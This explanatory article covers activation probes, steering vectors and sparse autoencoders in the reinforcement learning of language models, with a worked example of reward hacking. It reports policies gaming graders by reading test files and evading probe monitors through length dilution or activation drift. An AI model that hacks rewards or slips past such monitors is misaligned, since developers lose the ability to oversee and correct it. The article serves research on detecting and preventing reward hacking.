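# Activation-Level Interventions in the Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

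## The training loop and the points where activations can enter it

Language models are trained in several stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes what the model does with that ability, such as whether it answers questions, follows instructions or writes code that runs. Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

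Normally the score depends only on the text the model produces. Activation-level interventions also use the numbers the model computes while producing it. Some methods only read these numbers, for instance to detect cheating, while others change them when the model is generating text or being trained. Training against an internal signal can make that signal unreliable for monitoring.

### One training step

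The model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning theory means a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, this rule assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$ given a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights.

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a programming problem. The trainer samples several complete outputs, called rollouts, from the policy. The rollouts differ because sampling is random. A grader then assigns each rollout a number, the reward. The grader may be a reward model (a second network that predicts human preferences) or an automatic checker that runs unit tests or compares the final answer with the known one.

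The goal is to raise the expected reward, and the obvious obstacle is that nobody can differentiate through a batch of unit tests. The policy gradient gets around this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

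The right-hand side needs only samples, their rewards, and the gradient of the policy's own log-probabilities, all of which the trainer has. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the expression into a direction in weight space that makes the sampled output more likely and a number for how good the output was. The update moves the weights along that direction if the number is positive and against it if the number is negative.

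Raw rewards make that number noisy. If every rollout earns between 7 and 9, the update pushes every rollout up, and the useful information is in the small differences between rewards. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward to get the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the particular rollout leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is zero.

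An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. GRPO samples $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

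With one reward per output, every token of rollout $i$ receives the same $A_i$. This signal is crude because one bad line in an 800-token solution gets the same value as the other lines, and their effects can be separated only over many rollouts.

The last ingredient is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began:

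$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

A common estimate of the KL penalty multiplies $\beta$ by the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for each token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the penalty for that token is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. The penalty is used because a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Many later projects that train reasoning with automatic checkers set it to zero, including *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, 2026).

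### Four rollouts, one of them a hack

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the checker gives 1 if all unit tests pass and 0 otherwise. The policy produces four rollouts.

| Rollout | What the code does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the list and takes the middle | 1 | +1 |
| B | Opens the test file and returns the stored answers | 1 | +1 |
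| C | Mishandles lists of even length | 0 | −1 |
| D | Crashes on a syntax error | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5, each reward lies 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are plus and minus one. Their exact size depends on how one computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, also mentions. Zeng and colleagues use the sample version, which divides by $G-1$ and would give ±0.87 here. The difference does not affect anything below.

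Write $s_A$ for the gradient of the log-probability of rollout A, and likewise for the others. The update for this prompt, leaving the KL term aside, is

$$g = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(s_A + s_B - s_C - s_D).$$

A and B enter the update with the same coefficient. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With right-or-wrong rewards, a GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the successes and that of the failures, so how a response succeeded doesn't affect its weight.

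Rollout B is a reward hack because it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader instead of doing what the developers intended. Such flaws are normal in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) treats nearly every practical reward as a proxy for the one developers would want if they could write it down. Unit tests cover only some of the ways code can go wrong, and graders for mathematics usually check only the final answer, which they sometimes fail to parse.

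The update may even reinforce the hack, B, more strongly than the honest solution, A. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each rollout, so if B is 40 tokens long and A is 400, each token of B gets ten times the weight. On a problem that the policy cannot yet solve, a hack may be the only success in the group, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean then falls to 0.25, the standard deviation falls to 0.43, and the hack's advantage rises to +1.73. Once the policy hacks every time, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer changes the policy. Bay and Yearick call groups with identical rewards silent. Such groups are common in ordinary training too. On Big-Math, a large set of problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44% for groups of eight.

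It would be natural to expect the KL penalty to help. It does, but only to the extent that the starting model already preferred honest work. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a known closed form for the policy that maximises reward under the penalty:

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

A and B have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the odds between them remain the same as in the reference model. If the starting model was a hundred times more likely to solve this problem than to hack it, the ideal end point keeps those odds. On a hard problem, where the starting model was ten times more likely to hack than to solve, the ideal end point is a policy that mostly hacks.

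Shang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model with a single prompt, that a wrong reward on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affects the result of training. This is some reassurance about rare hacks, but the bound requires the initial probability of those outputs to be exponentially small in the length of training, so it guarantees little for a long run.

The basic case for looking inside the model is that A and B have the same score, so optimising that score cannot separate them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call this problem underspecification, meaning that many policies reach the same value of the training objective and selecting among them requires something outside the objective. Rollout B can be caught without looking inside the model. A better sandbox would hide the test file, and a second language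 model that read the code would probably notice what it does. The case for using the model's internals is stronger when the text looks innocent, as in Fel and colleagues' example of a model that screens résumés. A judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but cannot tell from a single score on that résumé whether gender affected it.

### Activations and the tools that read and change them

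A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, every layer computes a vector called an activation, a list of usually thousands of numbers. The final layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token, while the earlier ones carry intermediate results.

If the vectors had only three numbers, a layer's activation might be $(2.0, -1.0, 0.5)$ just after the policy writes the line in rollout B that opens the test file. At the matching point in rollout A, it might be $(0.2, 1.0, 0.5)$.

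A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for some concept, in this case "is reading the tests". A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. With weights $(1.5, 0.5, -1.0)$ and constant $-1.0$, rollout B totals 1.0 and scores 0.73, while rollout A totals −0.7 and scores 0.33. Real probes can detect information that the text does not yet show. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes predicted whether a model's forthcoming answer would be correct.

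Adding a steering vector to an activation changes what the model computes next. One common method starts with a concept direction, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. If those averages are $(2, 0, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0, 0.5)$, the direction is $(1, 0, 0)$ after scaling to unit length. Adding twice that direction to rollout A's activation gives $(2.2, 1.0, 0.5)$. Every later layer then works from the altered vector, and if the direction captures the concept well, the model becomes more likely to look for the tests. Subtracting the direction makes this less likely.

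The same probe now scores rollout A at 0.91, although A's text has not changed. Reading and writing are separate operations, and the best directions for them can differ. In the example, the probe's weights do not point along $(1, 0, 0)$. Fel and colleagues explain that the directions differ in practice because a difference of averages estimates how activations move when the concept changes, provided that other factors stay fixed, whereas a probe can use any direction that detects the concept more accurately.

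The third tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. For rollout B, the active features might be "mentions a test file" at strength 3.1 and "file handling" at 1.4, with all others at zero. People or another language model name the features by examining the texts that activate them, though some features never get a convincing name. Because an SAE learns its dictionary without labels, it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can then use a feature's strength to detect a concept, or its direction as a steering vector.

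Bhalla and colleagues point out that a probe's output, an SAE feature's strength and the projection of an activation onto a steering vector can all be used to estimate the log-odds that an output expresses a given concept. A training loop that can use one of these estimates can use the others, though they may not be equally accurate.

### Five entry points

Activations can enter the loop at the reward. A probe on a model's activations grades the sampled outputs, while the sampling, the advantage calculation and the update stay the same. This is attractive when no checker exists. *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies this approach to open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer to compare against.

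They can also enter as a brake on a reward that comes from elsewhere. The trainer keeps the unit tests and subtracts a multiple of the concept score,

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Take a full point off rollout B and the group reads 1, 0, 0, 0. B now lies below the mean of 0.25, so the update pushes against it. Or the trainer can screen B, which means dropping it from the update altogether, so that training neither reinforces nor discourages it directly.

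Fel and colleagues list three models whose activations the probe can read: the current policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy, and a separate model that processes the generated text. They also show that a penalty on the policy's own activations can act through two gradients. One changes which rollouts the policy tends to produce. The other changes a rollout's score without changing its text, which training can do by moving the activations away from whatever the probe detects. Detaching the score removes the second gradient, so the score acts only as a number in the reward. If the score stays attached, the method no longer just reads activations, because the second gradient also trains the policy to change them.

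The third entry point is generation, where the trainer steers the policy as it produces rollouts. A policy can learn only from what it samples. If every rollout on a hard problem earns a reward of 0, steering may produce the one success the group needs to provide a learning signal. Zeng and colleagues sample eight rollouts per problem, two from the unsteered policy and two with each of three steering directions. They build the directions from differences between the activations of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. *VSPO* (2026) instead varies the strength of a single vector within the group, for example from −0.3 to 0.3 with an unsteered rollout at 0. In both methods, the steered rollouts come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, and Zeng and colleagues reweight the tokens to account for this.

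At the fourth entry point, the training text already exists, and the intervention acts while the optimiser computes the weight change. The best-known version keeps a model from learning a bad habit by adding the steering vector for that habit during the update. Bhalla and colleagues call the principle "explaining away". If the vector already makes the unwanted behaviour likely, there is little to gain from changing the weights to produce it, so the habit should disappear when the vector is removed after training. Their own experiments use preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and they expect the argument to apply to training for reasoning as well. A related method deletes the concept from the activations during training, so that the model has to learn the task without it. Fel and colleagues add a penalty on how strongly the model's output depends on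 a concept direction. The résumé model may still represent gender internally, but training penalises it whenever gender changes the score.

Both kinds of writing differ from the more familiar use of steering vectors, in which someone adds a vector to a finished model each time it runs. That use never changes the weights, and its effect ends when the vector is removed. In training, the vector is a temporary aid. Zeng and colleagues evaluate their models without steering because the weights are meant to keep what the steered rollouts uncovered.

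The fifth entry point removes that distinction. The trainer freezes the weights and uses the reward to train the steering vector, so the policy gradient is computed as before but updates a few thousand numbers instead of billions. The result is the original model plus a vector, and the training has an effect only while the vector is applied.

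## Reading a concept from activations during training

Using a probe to reward or penalise a rollout requires reducing many activations to one number. A model with 36 layers produces 14,400 vectors for a 400-token solution. Researchers must decide how to fit the probe, which examples to train it on, which tokens to count and which model's activations to read. Each decision affects what the policy learns from the score.

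### Detecting a concept and finding its direction

Take activations $z_i$ with labels $c_i$, where 1 means that the concept is present. A logistic probe picks the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i \big[c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\big], \qquad p_i = \sigma(w^\top z_i + b),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of means, which gave the concept direction in the earlier steering example, needs no optimisation. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the average activations with and without the concept, it is

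$$v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}.$$

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the concept always adds 2 to the first and doesn't change the second. Suppose also that something unrelated to the concept, such as the amount of code in the text, moves both numbers together. Three texts without the concept have activations (−3, −3), (0, 0) and (3, 3). The same texts with the concept have activations (−1, −3), (2, 0) and (5, 3).

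The two means are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0), exactly the direction in which the concept changes the activations. But this direction is a poor detector: the first number is −3, 0 and 3 in the texts without the concept and −1, 2 and 5 in the texts with it, so a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies two of the six. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0 for every text without the concept and 2 for every text with it. A logistic probe trained for long enough converges to this direction, (1, −1), because the second number lets it cancel the effect of the code. More generally, if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear detector is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, which usually points in a different direction from the difference of means.

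The probe's direction is the wrong one for steering here, because steering along it would change a number that the concept doesn't affect. Fel and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained image classifiers not to rely on the background behind a bird. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was about 90% when they penalised the difference-of-means direction and about 80% when they penalised a logistic probe's.

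The logistic probe detects the concept more accurately than the difference of means, but its accuracy depends on the two numbers continuing to move together. If training raises the second number by 2 in a text that has the concept, (2, 0) becomes (2, 2). The probe's reading then falls from 2 to 0, the value for a text without the concept, while the difference of means still gives 2. The more accurate detector can therefore give the policy an extra way to lower its score. How often this happens with real policies is an empirical question.

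### From token scores to one score per rollout

A probe usually scores every token, and the trainer has to combine, or pool, those scores. The simplest options are the mean and the maximum. Attention pooling learns a second number $q_j$ for each token, which sets how much its score $s_j$ counts:

$$s_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_j} s_j}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

A rolling mean averages each run of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

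Suppose rollout B from the median example, the one that opens the test file, has 40 tokens, of which eight consecutive tokens score 4 and the rest score −0.5. A second version of B adds 160 tokens of harmless comments, each scoring −0.5. The honest rollout A has 400 tokens, all scoring −0.5 except for one stray token that scores 3. In the attention row, each high-scoring token gets 20 times the weight of a token scoring −0.5.

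| Pooling | B | B with comments | Honest A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Attention | 3.25 | 1.55 | −0.33 |
| Highest mean of 8 tokens | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.06 |

The mean activation is easy to dilute, and a policy can learn to exploit this during reinforcement learning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in environments with loopholes. Their early logistic probes, which read either the mean activation or the last token, were very sensitive to response length, and the policy easily evaded them as its responses grew. They then switched to an attention-based probe.

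That design came from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. These probes were applied to users' prompts, not the model's answers, so the results only partly apply to rollouts. In the main test, most of the probes were trained on short prompts and then had to find a harmful request in up to a million tokens of ordinary code.

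| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax (sum of each head's highest token score) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention within windows of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
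| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

A probe can have several learned scorers, called heads. Ordinary attention fails on long prompts because even a heavily weighted token has little effect among hundreds of thousands of others. Taking each head's maximum over the tokens fixes this but makes the probe sensitive to stray tokens. Using windows of tokens is a reasonable compromise.

The overall figures need some care. The text of the paper has one windowed variant outperforming every language model tested, but its main table gives that variant an error of 2.50%, worse than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the differences are also within wide error bars. And the linear probes may be worse than they had to be. On public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, against about 0.95 for an earlier logistic regression, and they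 blame training settings tuned for larger probes. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

The choice of pooling also depends on when the signal appears. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked the signal through reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of reward hacking. Their monitor converts activations into SAE features, gives each token a probability of hacking, and averages over tokens and layers. It flags any response with an average of at least 0.5.

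In Llama the signal was high early and then declined. In Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late when hacking examples made up 5 or 10% of the fine-tuning data, and was spread more evenly at higher percentages. A probe that reads only the last token would therefore work much better for Qwen than for Llama. For the models fine-tuned on mixtures, the monitor agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.76 and 0.95.

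Wilhelm and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish activations of a model fine-tuned only on hacks from those of a model fine-tuned only on ordinary data, so every token from the first model was labeled as hacking, whatever the model was doing. The timing curves may therefore partly reflect differences in style between the two models. The hacking also came from imitating examples rather than from reinforcement learning, so the curves are weak evidence about when a hack discovered during training would show up.

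### Training data and the threshold

In-domain examples come from the same task as the training run. They give the most accurate probe, but collecting them requires examples of the very hacks the trainer wants the probe to prevent. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the policy can pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. They let three runs learn this hack, then fitted a probe to responses from those runs and from the initial model. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 92% of hacks on held-out problems.

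Sometimes the initial model already hacks often enough to provide examples for a probe. Fel and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which it may read one file but must not open another that holds the target number. Before training, the model opened the prohibited file in about 15% of rollouts, so they could fit a logistic probe to activations at the start of permitted and prohibited tool calls.

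Training a probe on out-of-domain examples avoids the problem because the probe learns a more general concept. For the coding task, Wong and colleagues trained one on datasets of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deliberate underperformance. Its AUROC was 0.84.

A trainer who wants a yes-or-no flag must then choose a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of honest rollouts that the probe flags, and recall is the share of hacks that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both. Trainers usually choose an acceptable false-positive rate and use the threshold that produces it on validation data.

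Setting the threshold for a target false-positive rate worked badly for the out-of-domain probe, because a threshold set on one kind of text may not give the same error rate on another. With a target of 1%, the false-positive rate on coding responses was 0.8%, but recall was only 13%. With a target of 5%, the false-positive rate was 9.6% and recall was 51%. With a target of 10%, the false-positive rate was 39.7% and recall was 88%.

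Suppose that 10 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, as might happen early in training. With the middle threshold, the probe flags about 5 hacks and 95 honest rollouts. With the loosest, it flags about 9 hacks and 393 honest rollouts. In both cases, nearly all the flagged rollouts are honest. If these false positives are random, they mostly add noise, but if honest rollouts with detailed comments trigger the probe, training will teach the policy to write fewer comments.

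Deployment and training need different thresholds. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because in deployment a false alarm affects a legitimate user. In training, a false alarm removes some learning signal, and Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false positives to get high recall.

A probe's recall may fall during training. In an environment where the model writes biographies and can earn reward by inventing facts, a hallucination probe had a recall of 68% on its evaluation data but about 30% on the hacks that appeared as training went on.

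It is possible to do without a threshold. Fel and colleagues take the highest token score $M_i$ in each rollout and compare it with the other rollouts for the same prompt:

$$s_i = \frac{M_i - \text{mean}(M)}{\text{std}(M)}.$$

This removes any constant offset in the probe's scores. But even if all 32 rollouts are honest, the one with the highest probe score loses reward, unless all 32 earned the same task reward, in which case the method turns the penalty off.

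### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the out-of-domain approach to build monitors for three large open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools). The concept direction is a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. Real agent transcripts are much longer and messier, so the main question is whether such a direction transfers to them.

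Goodfire reports that it does, and that the probes catch hacks that language models miss when reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activates it most. The top passages include one about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and one about an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither looks like the synthetic code, which is decent evidence that the direction captures something broader than a coding pattern.

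The probe is also likely to confuse reasoning about cheating with cheating itself, because both passages discuss cheating without being instances of it. An honest agent that notices a loophole and reasons about why not to use it might activate the same direction. High activation shows that the concept is present in the computation, but measuring how often the probe confuses the two requires labelled honest rollouts of this kind.

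The reported rate of reward hacking, 50 to 96% of rollouts, depends on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory. Counting only tampering with the grader would probably give a lower rate. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so independent replication is more important than usual.

Two of the uses it proposes do not change the reward. A monitor could pause a run when it detects a hack, or point developers to broken environments and impossible tasks so that they can fix them before training further. A false alarm then wastes someone's time, and the gradient does not reward the policy for avoiding the probe.

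### Whose activations the probe reads

Copying from memory is a good test of what different readers can detect. Suppose a policy writes identical code in two rollouts, working out the solution in one and recalling it in the other. Any difference exists only in the policy's activations as it writes the code, so probing the current policy might detect it.

The policy's weights change with every update, while the probe normally stays fixed. The same text can therefore get different scores at step 10 and step 300. Detaching the score doesn't prevent this, because the activations still change for other reasons.

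A frozen reader is in effect a text judge whose score is read from activations. It always gives the same text the same score, so the policy can lower the score only by writing something different. The reader cannot distinguish the two solutions above, because their text is identical. It also lacks anything the policy has learned since training began, including knowledge of an exploit that the initial model would not recognise.

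A separate model also has no access to the policy's internal computation, but it can be larger and recognise more. It needs its own probe because activations from different models have different coordinates. Fel and colleagues describe one of their Countdown readers as a frozen base model, but they list it as a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, while the policy has 9 billion. It is therefore a separate model, and its size may explain some of its success.

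Wong and colleagues apply the probe to the current policy's activations, which they consider the realistic choice for large training runs. They also score the same text using the initial model's activations. If only the policy's score has fallen, the policy's representation has drifted, but if both scores have fallen, the text itself now scores as more innocent.

### What the readings cost

The current policy computes its activations as it writes the text, so reading them could in principle require no extra computation. However, training loops usually generate text with fast engines that return tokens and probabilities and discard the activations. Wong and colleagues generated text with one such engine, vLLM, then ran it through the model again with Hugging Face's software to collect the activations.

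The second pass is faster than generation because the model can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel. Most GRPO loops make such a pass anyway to compute log-probabilities, and those with a KL penalty also run the reference model. A trainer could save the activations of the policy or a frozen reader at that point, which would mostly require extra memory. Wong and colleagues' coding runs process 256 rollouts of up to 1,536 tokens per step. With 2,560 two-byte numbers per activation, the saved activations would take up at most 2 gigabytes per layer.

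The probe adds very little computation. Its hidden layer of 100 units needs about 256,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 4 billion for the policy. The language-model judge used in most of the experiments has 22 billion active parameters per token, so even an extra pass through a frozen 4-billion-parameter reader needs less than a fifth of the judge's computation. If the judge reasons first, it generates as many as 1,024 additional tokens per verdict. A separate reader as large as the judge would lose most of the saving in computation.

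Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper than language-model classifiers. That ratio assumes the activations are already available, as they are when Gemini answers a user, so it should not be applied to a training loop that needs another forward pass to get them. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though again with wide error bars.

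Wong and colleagues report that each training run took 8 to 12 hours on one H200, a data-centre GPU, depending mainly on how long it waited for language-model judges on an outside service. The total does not show how much of that time the probe took, and it presumably leaves out the judges' computation.

A trainer that reads activations in a second pass, after generation, cannot save compute by stopping a bad rollout early. Stopping early would require the sampling engine to expose activations during generation and the signal to appear early, as it does in Wilhelm and colleagues' Llama models.

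Getting the examples to train a probe can take more compute than running it. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on long prompts, the activations no longer fitted in accelerator memory, and training took 22 times as much compute as on short ones. The three runs that supplied the hacks for the in-domain coding probe would have taken about 24 to 36 GPU-hours at Wong and colleagues' rate, before the first monitored run began.

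## Probe scores as the reward

Rewarding a language model for factual accuracy takes many web searches, because every date, name and citation in a long answer has to be checked. *Features as Rewards* describes a way to do most of this checking once, before the reinforcement learning starts. Researchers at Goodfire had a larger model check millions of claims, fitted probes to its verdicts, and then trained a language model using the probes' scores as the reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR).

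### From a claim to a reward

The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. The prompts came from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on biography, medicine, law and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the verifiable claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice using web search. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported, and the rest were unresolved. A typical answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

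Suppose Gemma writes that Marie Curie was born in 1871, when the right year is 1867. RLFR deals with the error as follows.

1. A localisation probe reads the activations at each token and marks the tokens that make up one claim, here "1871".
2. A classification probe reads the activations across those tokens and estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.
3. If the probability is high enough, the policy gets a separate prompt pointing to the claim. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short continuation. A correction gives the right year, while a retraction only tells the reader that the year may be wrong.
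4. One probe grades corrections and another grades retractions. Each estimates the probability that the continuation resolved the error.
5. The update makes high-scoring continuations more likely.

The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the initial Gemma model, which reads the text and rates how legible it is and how well it stays on topic. A garbled continuation therefore gets a low reward even if its probe score is high.

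Before training, only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions succeeded, so a policy rewarded only for success would probably learn to retract almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers also added a term that pushes the mix towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions, and adjusted its weight during training.

The correction and retraction probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the initial Gemma model, so the policy can raise the score only by changing its text. The localisation and classification probes have to work while the trained policy is answering, so at that stage they run on its own activations.

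### The 58% reduction

*Features as Rewards* reports 58% fewer hallucinations on held-out prompts. This figure is for the trained model with the probes still running and the reward probes used to pick the best of 32 sampled continuations for each flagged claim.

For every 100 hallucinations the original model produces, the trained model on its own produces about 90 on the same prompts. If the system inserts each correction or retraction into the answer before the model writes the rest, the later text contains fewer errors, and the total drops to 55. The corrections and retractions then resolve a net 13 more, leaving 42.

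Training alone therefore achieved a 10% reduction, or one or two fewer errors in an answer that would have had 15. Even this effect was indirect, because training rewarded the corrections and retractions and never the original answers. Much of the rest of the 58% reduction comes from the set-up around the model. According to Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards*, inserting interventions written by the untrained Gemma model reduced later errors by 24.9%. The untrained model's overall reduction was close to the 31% that the trained model achieved when its interventions were kept out of the answer. Roughly half of the 58% could probably have been achieved without any reinforcement learning.

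Some of the reported reduction in hallucinations also comes from retractions, which are better than confident falsehoods but don't give the reader the right fact. With insertion switched on, the monitoring probes detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the policy could learn to make such claims, and the evaluation would count this as an improvement. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

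The checks for side effects were mostly reassuring. The trained model's answers contained an average of 63.4 claims, against 63.6 for the original model, so the drop in errors did not come from saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. However, the original Gemma model scored only 23.3% on the MATH benchmark in this evaluation, against a published 83.8%, so the evaluation captured little of the model's mathematical ability and could easily have missed moderate damage to it.

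The reward probes were also useful for best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces $N$ outputs and a scorer picks one. Here a vote among the samples first decides whether to correct or retract, and the probe then picks the highest-scoring sample with the winning action. With 256 samples from the untrained model, this resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the errors than having Gemma rate its own continuations from 1 to 10. Goodfire takes this as evidence that ranking the continuations by Gemma's activations works better than asking Gemma to rate them. That may be right, but the comparison favors the probes, which learned from about 489,000 graded corrections and 138,000 graded retractions, while Gemma got only instructions.

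Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check each continuation would have cost an estimated $344,000. Goodfire's summary gives roughly $2,500 for the whole run, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure for rewards alone. The $3,800 also excludes the cost of labelling, for which Gemini checked 5 million claims twice in batches of ten, using around a million calls with web search. The saving is much larger for a developer who can use the same probes in many runs.

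### Putting the probe on a separate judge

The probe can also be attached to a model used only for grading. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on science questions that come with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, receives the question, the answer and one criterion. A linear probe reads the activation at the last token and estimates the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The reward combines these probabilities using the rubric's weights.

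GPT-4o supplied the training labels. After training on 50 questions (about 750 labels), the probe already agreed fairly well with GPT-4o on new questions. Macro-F1, the measure of agreement, averages the F1 scores for criteria the answer meets and criteria it doesn't.

| Training questions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 0.805 |
| 250 | 0.818 |
| 500 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 0.834 |

When the same model wrote its verdicts as text, it reached only 0.443. Fine-tuning it on GPT-4o's verdicts raised this to 0.708. So training on the labels accounts for much of the probe's lead, but reading the activations seems to help too.

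Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO. They changed only the judge from run to run, and GPT-4o scored the final policies.

| Judge supplying the reward | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Final policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe on 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 |
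| Probe on 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 |
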